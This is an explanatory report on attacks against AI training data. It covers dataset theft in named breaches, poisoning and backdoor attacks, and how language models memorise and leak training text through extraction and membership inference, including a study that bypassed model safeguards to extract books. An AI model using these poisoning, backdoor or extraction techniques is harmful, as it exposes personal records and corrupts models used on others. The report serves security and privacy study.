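# Data breaches and poisoning of AI training data: how confidentiality and integrity harms differ

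## Confidentiality and integrity of training data: the basic distinction

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Reading or copying it without permission violates its confidentiality, while adding to it, altering it or relabelling it without permission violates its integrity. A single break-in may allow both, but the consequences differ. If thieves copy a hospital's records, the patients in those records lose their privacy, but a diagnostic model trained on them works as it did before. If intruders falsify the records before training, the model may give wrong answers about other patients, even patients who do not appear in the records.

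### How developers train a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer supplies examples, usually inputs paired with correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers as close as possible to the correct ones.

Linear regression, the kind of model that Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, set out to attack and defend, shows the procedure at its simplest. The model is f(x) = w·x + b. Here x is a list of facts about one case, such as a borrower's income and debts, w holds a weight for each fact, and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that make the average squared error over the n examples as small as possible:

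(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. Some versions add a penalty for large weights. After training, the developer can put the examples away and apply f to people it has never met in any record.

Large language models follow the same principle, but with far more parameters and in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the correct answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power spent on it. Fine-tuning then adapts the model using a smaller, more carefully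 chosen dataset. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, people wrote ideal responses for the model to imitate and compared alternative responses. A second model learned to predict their preferences, and the developers trained the main model to produce text that the second one scored highly. The scraped web pages, the written responses and the comparisons are all training data, and an attacker could target any of them.

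### Who handles the data

Data passes through several organisations on its way from a person's record or web page to the finished model, and these organisations may have no contract with one another. Website owners publish the text and images that developers scrape. Dataset publishers collect such material for others to use. Some distribute only a list of web addresses, so each user downloads the content afresh and gets whatever the current owner of the address has put there. Contractors and other paid participants write, label and rank examples. A cloud provider may store the data or run the training. Another company may then fine-tune the finished model on its own customers' records. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this division of labour is more common for generative AI, which produces text or images, than for predictive AI, which sorts cases into classes or estimates a number.

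The harm each party could do depends on its role in producing or handling the training data. The owner of a public website can change what a scraper collects but gains no access to the rest of the dataset. A contractor who labels medical scans can both see them and mislabel them. An employee at a storage company may be able to copy the whole dataset but have no practical way of getting altered files into the developer's pipeline. Jagielski and colleagues describe a proposed form of personalised medicine in which patients' devices send in sensor measurements and the system adjusts treatment based on the pooled data. Someone who controls a few devices can submit false readings, which then help train models that doctors use for many patients. This attacker can add to the training data without needing to see any other patient's measurements.

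Mistakes and manipulations in training data also carry over to later models. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that inaccurate material can compromise the models trained on it and any further models built on those. It advises buyers of third-party data to check it on arrival and protect it afterwards, since outsiders can tamper with it before delivery and insiders can do so later.

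### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long had three main aims, which *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide for businesses, defines in the usual way. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may access and disclose information, including protections for personal privacy. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that people entitled to the information can get and use it reliably and on time.

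European data protection law follows the same division. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach broadly, covering destruction, loss and alteration as well as disclosure and access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divide such breaches into confidentiality, integrity and availability breaches, and add that one incident can be all three at once. For example, an intruder might copy a customer database, edit some entries and then delete the original.

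Most people take "data breach" to mean that data was stolen or exposed, and the term has that meaning here except where a law's definition matters. The GDPR's definition is broader, which matters to AI developers because secretly altering the personal data in a training set is a breach even if nobody outside ever learns what the data contained. Adding invented records that describe no real person is a harder case, because the regulation covers only breaches of personal data.

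### Poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three main classes of attack. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, most often by inserting or modifying examples, so that the model misbehaves. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to the trained model so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by changing an image in small ways that a person would overlook. In privacy attacks, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model's design and parameters, typically by querying the model and studying its replies.

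The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves other intrusions to traditional cybersecurity, so it has no class for the theft of a dataset from a server. The table adds one because theft is the most direct way for training data to lose its confidentiality.

| Property lost | Attack on the data or the training | Attack on the model in use |
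|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Theft or exposure of the dataset (outside the NIST taxonomy) | Privacy attacks |
| Integrity | Poisoning | Evasion |

Keeping data secret during training and preventing the trained model from revealing it are separate problems with separate defences. Cryptographic methods can keep training data secret from the computers that process it, but a model trained this way may still reveal parts of the data to anyone who can query it. Integrity attacks also divide into those made during training and those made during use, with backdoor attacks as the one known exception. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker has to plant it during training and present the trigger during use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training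 and test data.

Evasion fits the integrity row somewhat loosely, because the training data and parameters stay intact and only the output is altered to serve the attacker's purpose. Availability has no row because pure availability attacks, which slow a system down or make it waste energy, have little to do with what the training data contains. The NIST scheme for generative AI also includes misuse as an attacker's goal, which means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output.

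Machine-learning researchers use "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality". It is their top-level term for both the exposure of training data and the theft of a model's parameters, although the theft of parameters may involve no personal information.

### Two senses of "integrity"

A more troublesome difference concerns integrity. In information security, any unauthorised change to data counts as a loss of integrity. Cawthra and colleagues define data integrity as the property that data "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner", and their examples of attacks on it include insertion and deletion. NIST's online glossary gives a nearly identical definition from the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which also covers destruction. By this standard, all data poisoning is a loss of integrity, whatever the attacker's aim.

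Machine-learning papers often divide poisoning by its effect on the model. Jagielski and colleagues call it a "poisoning availability attack" when the attacker wants to spoil predictions indiscriminately, and a "poisoning integrity attack" when the attacker wants to cause particular errors without changing other predictions. The two are mathematically similar. In both, the attacker looks for the set of false examples that will do the most damage after training. The attacker measures that damage on clean data in general for an availability attack, but only on the cases of interest for an integrity attack.

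Machine-learning researchers and security auditors can correctly classify the same attack in different ways. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers sent spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. Filters trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well, often enough to make them unusable. Machine-learning researchers call this an availability attack because of its effect on the service. A security auditor would record a loss of integrity because someone had corrupted the training data.

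Security writers are not always consistent either. Cawthra and colleagues class ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for ransom, as a type of data integrity attack. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations, gives the example of a hospital hit by ransomware and focuses on cancelled operations and systems that staff could not use, which is a loss of availability.

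The rest of this report uses "integrity" in the wide sense, so poisoning is a loss of integrity whether it degrades every prediction or only one. The narrower distinction is still useful, so the report calls the first kind of poisoning "indiscriminate" and the second "targeted". Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine measurements of accuracy, but targeted poisoning affects so few predictions that those measurements may hardly change.

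### Reading, writing and who bears the harm

A model's parameters are a function of its training data. An intruder who copies the dataset does not change it, so the same training procedure still produces the same model, but one who alters the dataset changes the data that the model is fitted to. According to the NSA and its partners, models learn their decision logic from data, and anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

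Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of three past borrowers, who paid interest of 4, 5 and 6 percent. The model uses no facts about the applicant and consists only of the constant b. The mean minimizes the average squared error, so the model's rate for every new applicant is 5 percent. A thief who copies the records learns what three people pay for their loans, but the next applicant still gets 5 percent. Now suppose an attacker cannot read the records but can insert one, and adds an invented borrower at 13 percent. The mean of the four records is 7, so every later applicant pays two percentage points too much, while the three real borrowers lose nothing. In a dataset of realistic size, a single false record would shift the average far less, but in the same direction.

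The example separates the people whom the training records describe from the people about whom, or for whom, the model produces outputs. As a first approximation, a loss of confidentiality exposes the people in the data and leaves the model unchanged, while a loss of integrity changes the model and affects the people it is used on. The EDPB's list of possible damage from a breach includes identity theft, fraud, discrimination and harm to reputation, and much of this damage depends on someone having learned something about a particular person. The duty to warn individuals likewise covers those whose personal data the breach has affected. An applicant who gets a bad quote from a poisoned model may have no data in the training set, and would then fall outside that duty.

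The approximation has several exceptions. The two groups often overlap, since a hospital may train a model on its patients and then use it to treat them. Altered records can also harm the people they describe without a model being involved, if staff consult the same records directly. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, gives the example of a hospital that assigns patients to inadequate procedures because someone has tampered with its data. Evasion is another exception, because the people the model is used on get wrong outputs even though nobody has altered the training data or the parameters.

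Not all changes to the data affect everyone. Targeted poisoning may affect a single person, and a backdoor may affect nobody until someone presents the trigger. One kind of access can also help an attacker gain the other. Vassilev and colleagues point out that knowing the training data can be crucial for stronger attacks on a model, even if the attacker cannot modify the data. Their index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning under both privacy compromises and integrity violations, because an attacker can write to the training data to make the model reveal information later.

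## How training datasets are stolen or exposed

A thief can steal training data without attacking the company that trains the model, because suppliers, hosting companies and research partners often hold copies. People also expose data by accident when they publish a dataset without noticing private material in it. The cases below all came to light in 2026. Some of the leaked material was not training data, since AI companies and their suppliers also hold records that may never be used to train a model, such as contractors' identity documents and customers' chats.

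### A compromised supplier: Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers. According to Nolan (2026), its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, which gave it the login details of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the site where Python programmers download packages. One version ran its hidden code when an application loaded the library, and the other ran it whenever Python started. Both collected cloud passwords, database logins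 and the keys that let one program log in to another, then sent them to the attackers' server. The malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" that the attack affected.

The confirmed facts come from Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the experts who work through the company. The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data that included the recipients' personal information. Mercor offered them 24 months of free credit monitoring and help restoring their identities. The Next Web reported that the malicious packages were released on 27 March, three days after Mercor says the access began. Mercor's date is probably more accurate because the company wrote the letter after completing its investigation. The version of the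 letter that Massachusetts published doesn't include the total number of people affected, and the types of data are left blank.

The figures for volume and for people come from hackers and lawsuits. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's appeal to possible claimants, breaks down a similar total:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs and Social Security numbers
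- about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

The firm's clients also allege that Mercor had gathered tax and banking details, facial biometrics and screenshots from workers' own devices. The breakdown fits the hackers' claim but does not independently confirm it, because the plaintiffs took their figures from public reporting. A plaintiff in an earlier suit, filed on 1 April, put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, but Mercor's letter does not support that figure or the others.

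These records mostly describe people who make training data or applied to do so. The thieves may also have taken the data those workers made, but that is less certain. In early April, Nolan found only unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked. The customers still took the possibility seriously. The Next Web, relaying a report in *Wired*, wrote that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment.

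### A compromised host: Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models, whose parameters anyone can download, for other companies. Those companies may send it text to process, examples for fine-tuning or the keys to their own storage. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission.

Fireworks disclosed more damage over the following month. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's bulletins. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached the passwords and keys that some customers stored for testing models, and that it had no evidence of access to datasets or training data. On 9 November, after outside investigators had examined the systems, it added that the intruder had obtained datasets and incomplete model weights (parameters) from a limited set of accounts. The company has not explained how the internal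 credentials leaked.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, also reports a second intrusion, which began on 23 October when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks blames a group that makes its money by selling stolen access to AI models, so the attackers may have obtained the datasets while trying to steal something else.

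The word "datasets" is imprecise here, as statements by three of the customers show. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the clearest loss of training data. Cursor makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, and it kept traces, or step-by-step records, of the agent's sessions. It had permission to train models on traces from users who had not switched on its Privacy Mode. It shared some of these traces, mostly from 2025, with Fireworks through an online storage area, and the attacker copied them using a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. Cursor says the theft affected under 0.05 percent of users outside Privacy Mode.

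The storage area was read-only, so the attacker could copy the training examples but not change them there. This made the breach, at first, an unusually pure loss of confidentiality. The harm later spread because a few traces contained login credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into other systems and eventually tamper with software.

A breach at Fireworks AI exposed chats between customers and the AI assistant of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks was using a trained model to sort the chats into categories for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion does not describe the chats as training data. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test material. Four days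 later, it warned that customer data might be involved after all. The breach affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the chats had no label showing who wrote them. Even unlabelled chats could contain passwords, so Notion advised customers to replace any they had pasted in.

Uber lost far more sensitive records. According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), the attackers obtained images of driving licences, names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Arghire (2026), in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*, identifies the victims as Uber drivers. The records were in cloud storage that Uber had set up for a service provider. The attackers used the provider's valid credentials, so Uber's security systems raised no alarm.

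Uber has confirmed that the provider was Fireworks, but nobody has shown that the licences were training data. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, found it unclear why a company that runs AI models had access to them. Uber referred questions to Fireworks, which did not answer the specific ones. Fireworks might have been fine-tuning a model to read licences, which would make the images training data, or it might have been running an existing model on them, but the drivers are equally exposed in both cases.

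### Authorised users who break their terms: UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and lets accredited researchers study it. In April 2026, sellers offered some of that data on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. The data came from three Chinese research institutions that already had permission to use it, not from a hacker. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament on 23 April that there were at least three listings, and that at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Hallam, 2026, *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*).

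Alibaba and the Chinese government helped remove the listings, and UK Biobank cut off the three institutions. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the conduct "a clear breach of the contract" they had signed. Murray said the vendor did not believe anyone had bought the data, but copies could have changed hands outside the listings. How the files got from the institutions to the sellers was still under investigation.

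The files did not contain names, addresses or telephone numbers. Murray said they might include gender, age, month and year of birth, dates of attendance, socioeconomic status, sleep, diet, mental health and health outcomes. UK Biobank thought it unlikely in most circumstances that anyone could identify a volunteer from such data, but could not rule it out.

The risk depends on how many of these facts an outsider already knows about someone. Suppose, for illustration, that the volunteers' births are spread evenly over 30 years. Gender and month of birth then divide 500,000 people into 720 groups of about 700. If the file also gives the exact day each person attended, and attendances are spread evenly over 1,000 days, a volunteer would share all three facts with fewer than one other person on average, and about half the volunteers would share them with nobody. A relative or colleague who knew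 those facts could find the right row and read the rest of it. Less precise dates would protect volunteers much better, but Murray did not say how precise the dates were.

Hallam reports no link between the listings and the training of any model, but a medical dataset shared for AI research would have the same weakness. Accreditation lets the owner decide who gets access, but it cannot stop an accredited researcher from copying what they can see. Murray told Parliament of an earlier case in which Yale also had its accreditation suspended over a data breach. UK Biobank responded by temporarily closing its research platform while it imposed a strict limit on the size of files that users can take away. The limit makes it harder to remove the whole dataset at once, but someone could still take a small file on a few people.

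### Publication by mistake: credentials in public datasets

Many training datasets are public by design, which is a problem only if they contain something private. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, an average of about 37 per affected dataset. Anyone could get these credentials by downloading the files, without breaking into anything.

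The company verified that the credentials worked, so the total excludes expired keys and text that only looked like a key. It checked what the credentials gave access to using metadata, such as the size of a database, without reading the contents. The table lists some of the main types.

| Type of credential | Working credentials | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases holding 3.5 terabytes in total |
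| Google cloud service keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects, some apparently for healthcare or payments |
| Slack and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Workplace chat and email-sending accounts |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Storage including at least 51.7 terabytes that its owners had closed to the public |
| GitHub access tokens | 349 | Code repositories, 223 of the tokens with full permission to make changes |

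Many of these credentials opened nothing important. Database names often suggested tutorials or hobby projects, and half of the MongoDB databases, the most common type, held less than about 3 megabytes. A few were much larger, including one of 618 gigabytes. Truffle Security also reports that one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population, or about 300 million people. It kept the details for a later article, so this estimate is harder to assess than the count of credentials.

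If the estimate is right, the confidentiality loss could reach well beyond the people in the training dataset. That one credential in the dataset gave access to a separate collection of records, and the people in those records need not appear in the dataset themselves.

In one case, someone gave a chatbot some code containing a working Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it spread through other datasets. Deleting the original would leave those copies in place. The company can still make every copy of the key useless by canceling it, but a patient has no similar remedy for a diagnosis leaked in the same way.

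The scan searched for credentials, so it gives no estimate of how many names, faces or medical details public datasets contain. These personal details are harder to count. Software can test whether a key works, but a name in scraped text may belong to a private person, a public figure or a fictional character, and some people will have deliberately published their own information.

### What the losses cost the developer

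Copying a dataset does not change the model trained on it, but the developer can still lose a great deal. The Next Web reports that Mercor's customers worried most that outsiders might learn how they select data, instruct labellers and plan their training. A competitor can assemble a similar dataset, but it is harder to work out which examples are worth paying for and what counts as a good answer. Labelling instructions may spell out these decisions, saving a rival months of trial and error. Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, so one breach could have exposed the methods of all of them. No one has publicly confirmed that these methods leaked. If they did, the developers cannot make them secret again.

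Precautions after a breach also take time and money. Cursor replaced all the credentials used in its internal systems, moved its work away from Fireworks and temporarily shut down some of its own services, including ones it had no evidence the attacker had touched. Notion switched off the feature that relied on Fireworks. Meta's pause cut off a source of new training data, which could delay a future model or leave it with fewer expert examples.

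## How a trained model gives away its training data

A dataset kept on a secure server can still leak through a model trained on it, because the model's parameters store the text of some examples. In the worst case, the model reproduces a record word for word. In milder cases, an attacker learns only that a particular record was in the training data.

### Why models memorise some records

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which occurs in a model's parameters, from extraction, which occurs in its output. A model may store a passage that no known prompt will make it output, so a failed extraction attempt does not prove that the passage is absent.

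Language models memorise because of what training rewards. For each training text, the algorithm tries to reduce the loss

−Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token tₖ after the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model predicts the text well. General patterns are enough for much clinical prose: after "the patient denies chest", the next word in thousands of notes is "pain". No general pattern predicts a patient's telephone number, so the algorithm can reduce the loss on those digits only by fitting the parameters to that particular number. Each further copy of the number pushes the parameters the same way again.

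The records most at risk are unlike the rest of the data but occur in it several times, such as an unusual medical history that doctors paste from one note into the next. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), found that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were log-linear, so doubling any one of them adds roughly the same amount each time.

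In an existing model, it is hard to tell whether repetition caused the memorisation or the text was simply easy to predict. To separate the two, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same web text but inserted extra passages, including invented biographies, into the data for one model of each pair. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appeared once was memorised better in a corpus of 100 billion tokens than in one of 500 billion. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. Both results are more reassuring for pretraining on the web than for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes, because the hospital's dataset is small and its records come last in training.

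Developers often delete duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation, but near-copies also contribute to it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages into training data along with altered versions of them. A version with 10 tokens replaced added 60 to 65 percent as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still added 13 to 19 percent. They also examined a public training corpus whose publishers had already removed duplicate documents. Passages that still had 1,000 exact copies in the corpus also had, on average, about 3,000 near-copies that differed in at most a tenth of their tokens, which software that looks only for exact matches would miss.

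### Extracting text from language models

Researchers usually show that a model has memorised text by extracting it. In a common test, they take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. According to Cooper, 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is the accepted minimum for claiming extraction, because shorter matches may be coincidence.

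The early experiments used similar reasoning without always knowing what was in the training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers generated large amounts of text with a language model and looked for passages that it predicted much better than a second model did. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of attacks on medical models, notes that Carlini and his colleagues found memorisation even in models that had not overfitted, that is, models that also did well on new text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

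Later experiments recovered whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a few opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the most they recovered of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

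| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to defeat safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by safety. Even the 4 percent came to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tested a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could continue it. This makes it unlikely that the models were guessing the text of the other books.

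These results have limited relevance for people whose details are in training data. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised, and still recovered 10 percent or less of the book in most runs. Popular books also appear on the web in many copies and quotations, while a private person's details may appear only once. The experiments show that commercial models can store and release very long texts, but they don't measure how often such models release personal records.

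Loose measurement can exaggerate extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book, a result disputed by Cooper, who also co-led the book study. The experiment prompted a model with detailed summaries of a book's passages, generated 100 outputs for each, and counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book as memorised. The outputs contain about 100 times as much text as the book, so many short matches will occur by chance, and the summaries may give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning reveals a great deal of memorised text. But Cooper objects that without a control test on books the model had not seen, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent was memorised.

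### Extracting health records

Medical notes make false matches even more likely, because doctors use templates and stock phrases. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 hospital records from Yale to suggest diagnoses. When they prompted it with the first 500 tokens of a record, 28 percent of its responses matched the record for at least 30 tokens in a row. The rate for the original model was 7 percent, presumably because some of the text was predictable. With 50-token prompts, the rates were 2.3 percent for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original.

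The fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US law covers, across 10,000 responses: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This is not the number of patients exposed, because one response can contain several items and some names may belong to doctors. In a closer check of 200 responses, reviewers found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive items, such as a history of drug use. The team had deliberately left the records unredacted, but the software's misses suggest that automatic redaction would not have removed everything.

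Stopping the training earlier would have reduced memorisation but also made the model less accurate. In a related medical model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes after that raised the share of responses with a 30-token match from 7.5 to 11.6 percent and made the diagnoses worse.

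An attacker who already has the first page of a patient's record has less to gain than one who knows only the patient's name. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, therefore varied what the attacker knows. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 family-practice notes about 26,948 patients, then asked it to write notes about particular patients and checked whether the generated notes revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For comparison, they ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

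The table gives the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in the training data | Difference from patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
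| The same, plus name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.739 | +0.223 |

An appointment reminder could contain the details in the last row. With those details, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. Much of the copied text was harmless, since 36 percent of the copied tokens came from templates and 45 percent of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

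The experiment shows that serious leakage can happen, but not how common it is. The notes still contained names, every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses, and the model had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found much less leakage from a different kind of model, which they trained on the hospital histories of 228,508 patients, written as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of prose. Their tests resemble those that Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) proposed in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Given part of a history, the model predicted the next 100 codes at most 0.7 percentage points better for patients in the training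 data than for others. Given just enough of a history to single out one patient with depression, it produced the diagnosis in 16.4 percent of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8 percent for others.

The team also trained a second version of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's history. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label, so any success must come from memorisation. The highest AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored a perfect 1.000, which confirmed that the test could detect strong memorisation.

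Several differences could explain why one team found so much more leakage than the other. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had about 50 times as many parameters per token of medical training data as the other team's model. The notes it was trained on also contained names that an attacker could use as a prompt, and repeated passages that doctors had copied from earlier notes. No one has varied these factors one at a time using the same patients' data, so their relative importance is unknown.

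### Membership inference as a statistical test

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. Every patient in the training data of Ronaghi and colleagues had at least one of six stigmatised diagnoses, so anyone who could show that a person was in the data would learn something about that person's health, even without extracting any text from the model.

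The simplest test measures the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as part of the training data if the loss is low. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this test produces many false positives because some records are easy for any model to predict, even if it didn't train on them.

A better test compares how well the model fits the record with how well it would have fitted it had the developer left the record out. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, does this by training many reference models on random samples of similar data, some with the record x and some without it. The two groups show what range of losses to expect in each case. If ℓ is the target model's loss on x, the attacker calculates

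Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x was in the training data) / p(ℓ | x was not in the training data)

and guesses "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target's loss on a record is 2.0. Reference models have an average loss of 2.1 on the record if they were trained on it and 2.6 if they weren't. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 79, which is strong evidence of membership. For a record made of stock phrases, both groups might average 2.0, and the same target loss would give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence of membership.

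The threshold determines the test's true-positive rate, the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. Average accuracy combines the two rates and can be very misleading when members are rare.

A hypothetical model is trained on data from 1,000 patients in a town of 100,000 people. One test for whether a person's data was used in training has a true-positive rate of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 30 percent, for an average accuracy of 70 percent. Applied to the whole town, it correctly flags 700 patients but wrongly flags 29,700 other people, so only 2.3 percent of its positive results are right. A second test has a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. Its average accuracy is about 52 percent, little better than a coin toss, but it flags 50 patients and only about 10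 other people, so five of every six positive results are right. The second test is a greater threat to those 50 patients, which is why researchers look at the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low.

Base rates also qualify one result from Ronaghi and colleagues. When the attacker had the appointment details, every generated note that attributed HIV to a patient in the training data was correct. But about 46 percent of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9 percent of the whole training group. A false-positive rate of 1 percent could easily have gone unnoticed among the 109 test patients without HIV. Across the whole training group, it would produce about 267 false reports, which is more than the number of patients who have HIV (roughly 243).

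### How well membership inference works on language models

Researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models. Some early papers reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they used older texts as members and texts written after the training data ended as non-members, so a test could succeed by recognising newer topics or vocabulary. In controlled comparisons, the same methods often did barely better than guessing. These poor results could have meant that language models reveal little about membership, or only that the tests were weak, since most avoided the heavy computation needed to train reference models.

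In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used LiRA to attack models of the same sizes. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data, its AUC never reached 0.7. More passes made the models more vulnerable. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

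LiRA rated how likely each text was to be in one model's training data, and 713 of the 1,000 texts it rated highest were. Half the texts in that experiment were in the training data, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1 percent had been in the training data, about 2.4 percent of the texts above the same threshold would have been.

These results suggest that typical text in a large pretraining corpus is fairly safe from this kind of test. A real attacker would do worse than Hayes and colleagues, who knew how the developer had trained the model and could use the same data. The results may not extend to a model that a hospital fine-tunes with several passes over a small dataset, or to commercial models far larger than 1 billion parameters. An attacker who can also poison the training data may be able to make a chosen record easier to detect.

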